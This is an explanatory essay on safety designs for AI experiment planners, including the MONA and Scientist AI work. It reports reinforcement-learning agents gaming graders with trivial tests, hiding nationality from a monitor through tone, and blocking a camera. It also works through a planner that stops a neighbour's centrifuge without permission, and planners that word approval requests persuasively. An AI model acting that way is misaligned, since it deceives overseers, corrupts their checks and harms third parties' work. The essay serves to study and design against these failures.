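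A bundle can also hide a step that people would reject. If "quiet reading" means stopping the neighbour's centrifuge and then taking a reading, and stopping it takes no time, the bundle gains 0.714 bits per slot, so a greedy planner will prefer it to the calibration bundle. A technician would probably never write such a bundle, but an AI system that writes bundles and earns credit for their information gain has the same incentives as a campaign-level planner. Choosing greedily among its bundles afterwards does not protect against such steps.

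The retry rule is less dangerous here, provided the score measures real information. "Read, and repeat if the result is 'contaminated'" gains 0.151 bits over an average of 1.5 slots, or 0.101 per slot, which is less than a plain reading gains. But if the score measures the stated certainty of an updater who doesn't know the rule and is already 80% sure the culture is clean, the bundle scores 0.130 bits per slot and a plain reading only 0.077. Whoever approves a bundle therefore needs to read every step in it, which gets harder as bundles get longer.

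### Planning with an approved list of actions

A lab could instead let the planner look ahead but restrict it to actions that people have approved, such as taking readings, calibrating the reader and running the lab's own equipment. The planner can then work out that it should calibrate once and read 14 cultures. It can't press the centrifuge's switch, because people haven't approved that action.

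*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes limits like these as sensible where people know which actions are risky. For example, a developer might stop a computer-using agent from permanently deleting files. The paper warns that safe boundaries are hard to draw in open-ended settings, because there are usually many ways to bring about the same result.

One of those ways might involve the lab's wiring. Suppose the freezer and steriliser share a circuit with the centrifuge, and switching both on together trips the breaker and stops the centrifuge. Both actions are on the approved list, and if the planner's model includes the wiring, the pair is as valuable as the forbidden switch. Nobody can review every possible sequence, because 12 approved actions and six slots allow nearly 3 million of them. The lab could forbid this pair once someone notices it, or use a path-specific objective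 that treats the centrifuge as delicate, which would remove the reward for stopping it by any route.

An approved list also rules out every useful preparation that nobody thought to include. The planner can still use some of these if the list lets it ask for permission. Suppose the lab can't calibrate, and asking the neighbour to pause the centrifuge uses a whole slot. If the neighbour agrees, the planner gets a quiet reading worth 0.714 bits, and if not, a noisy one worth 0.119. Asking is better than taking two noisy readings if the neighbour agrees more than about 17% of the time. Lookahead therefore often favours asking, but it also gives the planner a reason to word the request too persuasively, so a person should write the request.

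### Having a supervisor do the looking ahead

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is a way of training an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens early actions that lead to reward later, and so teaches the agent to set things up for itself. Farquhar and colleagues remove that link. Each action earns only

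r = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

For the lab with two slots, the rewards for the first action might be:

| First action | Immediate gain | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a reading | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.219 |
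| Calibrate the reader | 0 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Stop the centrifuge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent learns to calibrate because the supervisor knows what calibration is for and approves of it. It doesn't learn to stop the centrifuge, because the supervisor gives no credit for that, however much it would improve the next reading. Unlike any information score, approval can separate these two steps, because the supervisor can consider who owns the centrifuge.

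The result depends on how well the supervisor foresees the effects of an action. A supervisor who wrongly thinks that calibration will leave an error of 0.25 gives calibration only 0.189 bits of approval. The agent then takes two noisy readings instead and loses 0.495 bits. A supervisor who wrongly thinks the centrifuge belongs to the lab may approve stopping it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward expected under the best policy, one-step training finds a best policy. If the approval instead equals the future reward an expert would expect from carrying on alone, the agent does at least as well as the expert. They also prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control the approval itself, for instance by making a bad step sound useful.

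Experiments in three settings compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

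In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ordinary agent exceeded this while almost never triggering a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect its decisions. A laboratory planner could also pass information to its later self through the wording of its notes, where an auditor would be unlikely to find it.

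The third setting is closest to tampering with an instrument. On a small grid, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera, then collected points for both. When the approval was good, the one-step agent pushed in only one box, as intended. Training with MONA also eliminated camera blocking in an agent that initially always did it. When the approval was very noisy, agents needed to look several steps ahead to perform well, and in some of these cases they could do so without blocking the camera.

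The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of a language model made the decision from the agent's summary, and its score served as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to influence the fixed model. A laboratory supervisor who waits to see whether the next reading improves before approving a step would make the same mistake, because stopping the centrifuge does improve the reading. The supervisor can use general experience of what calibration does, but should judge the proposed step before seeing what it achieves. The supervisor should also ask "do we want this done?" rather than "will this give us better data?", because stopping the centrifuge would give better data.

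MONA doesn't stop tricks that need only one step. If the lab has carelessly asked whether the culture is contaminated now, sterilising the culture is rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps no larger than people can accurately evaluate. This also limits how much a lab should put in a bundle. When they changed the grid so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, agents could look further ahead before they began to cheat. A lab doesn't know in advance how many steps the shortest trick will take, so it should keep the steps short.

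The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good plans that its supervisor can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025, they considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct most cheating. The experiments show how the incentive works, but they used small, artificial tasks and don't measure how much scientific performance a lab would give up by using MONA.

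### From a generator of experiments to a predictor

The Scientist AI proposals separate prediction from action. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues describe how to train the part that suggests experiments. The system samples a candidate experiment, then a theory that might be true, then a result that the theory predicts. From these it calculates

log₂ [ p(y | θ, d) / p(y | d) ]

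which compares how probable the result is under that theory with how probable it is overall. For a calibrated reading at even odds, this is 0.926 when the reading is right and −3.32 when it is wrong. Since the reading is right 95% of the time, the average is 0.714 bits, the expected information gain. A neural network learns to estimate this average directly, and the generator then learns to suggest experiments with higher estimates more often.

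The generator samples experiments instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. This adds variety but doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate. Suppose it can propose taking two noisy readings, calibrating and then reading, or stopping the centrifuge instantly and reading twice. If it chose in proportion to information gain, it would propose stopping the centrifuge 49% of the time. The paper says only that the probability increases with the gain, so the actual share could be higher or lower. The generator also scores one experiment at a time, so calibration counts toward an experiment's score only if the experiment's description includes it, as when calibration and reading are bundled.

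People run the experiments, which gives them a chance to refuse. To keep tampering out of an experiment's scope, Bengio and colleagues would ask the AI to reason about a hypothetical world that its own computations can't affect. This should help prevent plans that depend on altering the AI's code. It doesn't protect the centrifuge, which is also in the hypothetical laboratory, so somebody would have to specify that it keeps running. The specification must also be consistent with what the system knows. If it describes something impossible, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, and any answer is formally acceptable. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the system to reject such queries.

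The guardrail adds another check by estimating the probability that a proposed action would violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. It blocks the action if that probability is too high. If it estimates a 30% chance that the centrifuge contains samples, and a 50% chance that stopping it would ruin them if so, the risk is 15%, and a 5% limit would block the action. If the centrifuge is probably empty, the action may pass even though nobody asked the neighbour. To prevent this, the rule has to treat using someone else's equipment without permission as a violation in itself.

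### Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues focus on the Predictor, the component that estimates probabilities. They train it to match the posterior given a fixed dataset, so manipulating future data collection doesn't improve its score in that training run. For example, if the Predictor could make next month's cultures easier to classify, its score wouldn't change, because those cultures aren't in the dataset.

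The more general requirement is consequence-invariance. Training may penalise the Predictor for giving the wrong probability that a centrifuge will stop, but it must not reward the Predictor because its answer caused the centrifuge to stop. The rule also covers choosing among saved versions of the Predictor, because developers who released several versions and kept the one with the best real-world results would be selecting it for its effects.

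Formally, a training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version alike, where the relabelling applies to possible futures and leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the predictor's published forecast, within limits of 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. To steer the number to +5, a predictor could forecast 75% for "right" whenever the number was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above.

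Left and right are interchangeable under the prior, so an invariant predictor's forecasts must mirror each other around zero. If it forecasts 75% for "right" at +3, it must forecast 25% at −3. A predictor steering towards +5 would forecast 75% at both, so the condition rules it out. The condition doesn't rule out steering towards zero, because that policy is its own mirror image. Stopping a centrifuge and leaving it running will rarely be interchangeable in this way, so the formal symmetry is of little use in analysing the choice between them. The simpler rule, that training contains no signal about consequences, matters more there. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the symmetry and this rule to future work.

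A performative prediction is a forecast that affects the outcome it predicts. Suppose the Predictor announces the probability that the bench will be quiet at three o'clock, and the neighbour reads it. If the probability is 50% or more, the neighbour assumes that someone needs quiet and usually moves the run, so the bench has a 90% chance of being quiet. If it is lower, the neighbour changes nothing, and the chance is 20%. Announcing either 90% or 20% would therefore be accurate. A system with a stake in better readings could announce 90% and get the centrifuge stopped without saying anything false.

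The 2026 paper expresses the requirement for a consistent forecast q as

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

where Q is the Predictor's probability for y given the context x, and "do" means that the system actually makes the announcement. During training, the Predictor would answer questions in which someone else has already supplied q, such as "how likely is a quiet bench if the system announces 20%?" It then has no announcement to choose. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, the organisation developing the system, describe the accurate evaluation of such questions as an open problem.

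Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold choose between 90% and 20% before the system announces anything. The scaffold is ordinary code around the Predictor that must follow explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest ignoring consequences and picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the less certain forecast, the rule picks 20%. A scaffold that chose by information gain would pick 90%. If the neighbour reacted in the opposite way, no announcement would be correct, and the scaffold could choose the forecast closest to being correct or announce nothing.

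### How the incentive could return

A scaffold can turn an honest Predictor into a campaign-level planner. It lists possible steps, asks the Predictor what data each would produce, calculates the expected information gain and runs the best sequence. The Predictor gives accurate answers throughout and has no preference about the centrifuge, but the scaffold still selects a plan that stops it. This happens even though an auditor can read the scaffold's explicit criterion, "maximise information gain", so auditability alone doesn't solve the problem. The criteria need to include the checks on the question, the updater's beliefs, permission and lost information.

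Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not, and they put the safety of agentic scaffolds outside the paper's scope. Their main theorem concerns the Predictor:

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The argument is that both are small for harms that require many coordinated errors. In one example, a harmful chatbot would have to get past the Predictor's safety check 100 times with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Ruining the neighbour's samples takes only one error, which 1% of predictors would make by the same illustrative figure, so this argument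 gives the neighbour little protection.

The guardrail also has to account for risk that accumulates over a sequence of steps. In the 2026 paper, it blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by more than a set limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and a campaign has six steps, each adding 0.5. Every step passes, but if the effects add up, the probability of harm rises from 1% to about 17%. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a risk budget for the whole deployment and dividing it among the releases. A lab could do this for each campaign.

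An incentive to manipulate could also return between training runs. Observations made after deployment may enter the next dataset, so this month's scaffold can influence the data that next month's Predictor learns from. This influence doesn't reward the current Predictor, whose training has finished, but it becomes a problem if developers compare systems using data that each system collected for itself.

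Suppose one scaffold tests cultures as they arrive, 30% of them contaminated, and another switches to a supplier with a 2% contamination rate. Even a Predictor that knows both rates still has 0.881 bits of uncertainty per culture for the first supplier and only 0.141 for the second. The second system looks much more accurate, although it has learned nothing more about detecting contamination. If developers keep the systems with the best scores, they will favour those that make their own data easier to predict, much as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Testing every system on the same frozen data, which none of them collected, removes this advantage.

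The next dataset could also be biased. Bengio and colleagues label each training record as a fact, such as a direct measurement, or as a claim by a named source. If the planner reports that a culture is clean, the record should state only that the planner reported this, so the Predictor can learn how reliable the planner is. But under the retry rule, the reading that the planner kept is a real measurement and could enter the dataset as a fact. The framework models which observations reach the dataset, so the Predictor could in principle correct for the missing ones, but it would need evidence of how the planner chose, which a complete instrument log provides.

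### Whether a disinterested system can do good science

According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the Scientist AI does not perform experiments or try to resolve uncertainty through them. If two theories fit all the past data equally well, it averages their predictions without trying to find out which theory is right.

One objection is that good science requires people to look for missing evidence. If both theories predict the same results for every routine measurement, the lab could collect routine data for years and remain at even odds, while one well-chosen intervention might settle the question. Preparation needs the same initiative, since a system that waits for data to arrive will never calibrate the reader. An active system can also react to a surprising result overnight, when nobody is there to ask the next question.

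A predictor can help people look for evidence without wanting to find it. A scientist can ask it what readings to expect with and without calibration, then use the answers to calculate that calibrating first gains 0.495 bits more. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that probabilistic predictions can support the design of experiments without a reinforcement learning agent. The lab then loses nothing on the experiments it thinks to compare.

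It may lose a good deal on the others. Somebody has to propose the decisive intervention before the Predictor can evaluate it, and an automated search through millions of sequences will find some that no person would have suggested. Adding such a search to the scaffold restores much of the scientific advantage, but also the incentive to interfere. Keeping the Predictor separate still helps, because a reviewer can ask it about the risks of a proposed step without relying on a system that gains from the step's approval.

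### Reviewing a proposed step

The designs have different weaknesses, so a lab can combine them:

| Design | Preparation it allows | Manipulation it can still reward | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice among bundles | Whatever someone has packaged with a measurement | Steps hidden inside a bundle | Misses sequences that nobody wrote |
| Lookahead over an approved list | Any sequence of listed actions | Harmful combinations of harmless actions | Leaves out useful actions that nobody listed |
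| One-step training with approval | Whatever the supervisor can see the point of | Persuading the supervisor, and tricks that need one step | Misses good plans that people don't understand |
| Predictor with a scaffold | Whatever the scaffold's rules permit | Anything the scaffold's own score rewards | People must propose experiments, or make an automated search safe |

For a routine campaign, a sensible combination is lookahead over an approved list, with a separate predictor to estimate gains and risks. Anything not on the list, and any unusual combination of listed actions, goes to a person. The review can follow five steps:

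1. Before the campaign begins, the people asking the question write down θ, including its date and the population it covers. They also record what they currently believe and who will draw conclusions from the data.
2. The planner describes everything the proposed step involves and compares its expected gain with that of the best alternative using the same time and materials. A separate estimator repeats the calculation. If the step gains nothing, the review ends.
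3. A reviewer checks whether the step could change θ, whether it would bias what any updater believes, whether it would hide or destroy information, and whose property or work it would affect.
4. Someone other than the planner approves or refuses the step before seeing any results from it. If it affects other people, they must agree too. The planner accepts a refusal and doesn't look for another route to the same effect.
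5. The instrument logs every run. The lab compares the results with the planner's predictions and can later add a reliable preparation to the approved list, with conditions on its use.

Suppose the reader is already calibrated and two slots remain. The planner proposes using one slot to keep the culture warm overnight, so that any contamination multiplies and becomes easier to see. It predicts that this will cut the error from 0.05 to 0.01. The one remaining reading would then provide 0.919 bits, compared with 0.880 for two readings without the wait.

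Warming the culture changes its present state but not its state on arrival, so θ stays the same. A technician might contaminate a clean tube while handling it, so the lab should treat a tube of sterile broth the same way and see whether anything grows. Overnight growth would also erase evidence of how contaminated the culture was at first, so the technician should freeze half of it beforehand. If other groups share the incubator, the lab needs to book space and seal the tube. If these conditions are met, warming the culture is ordinary preparation. The supervisor might still refuse it because it would delay the work by a night for only 0.039 bits of information.
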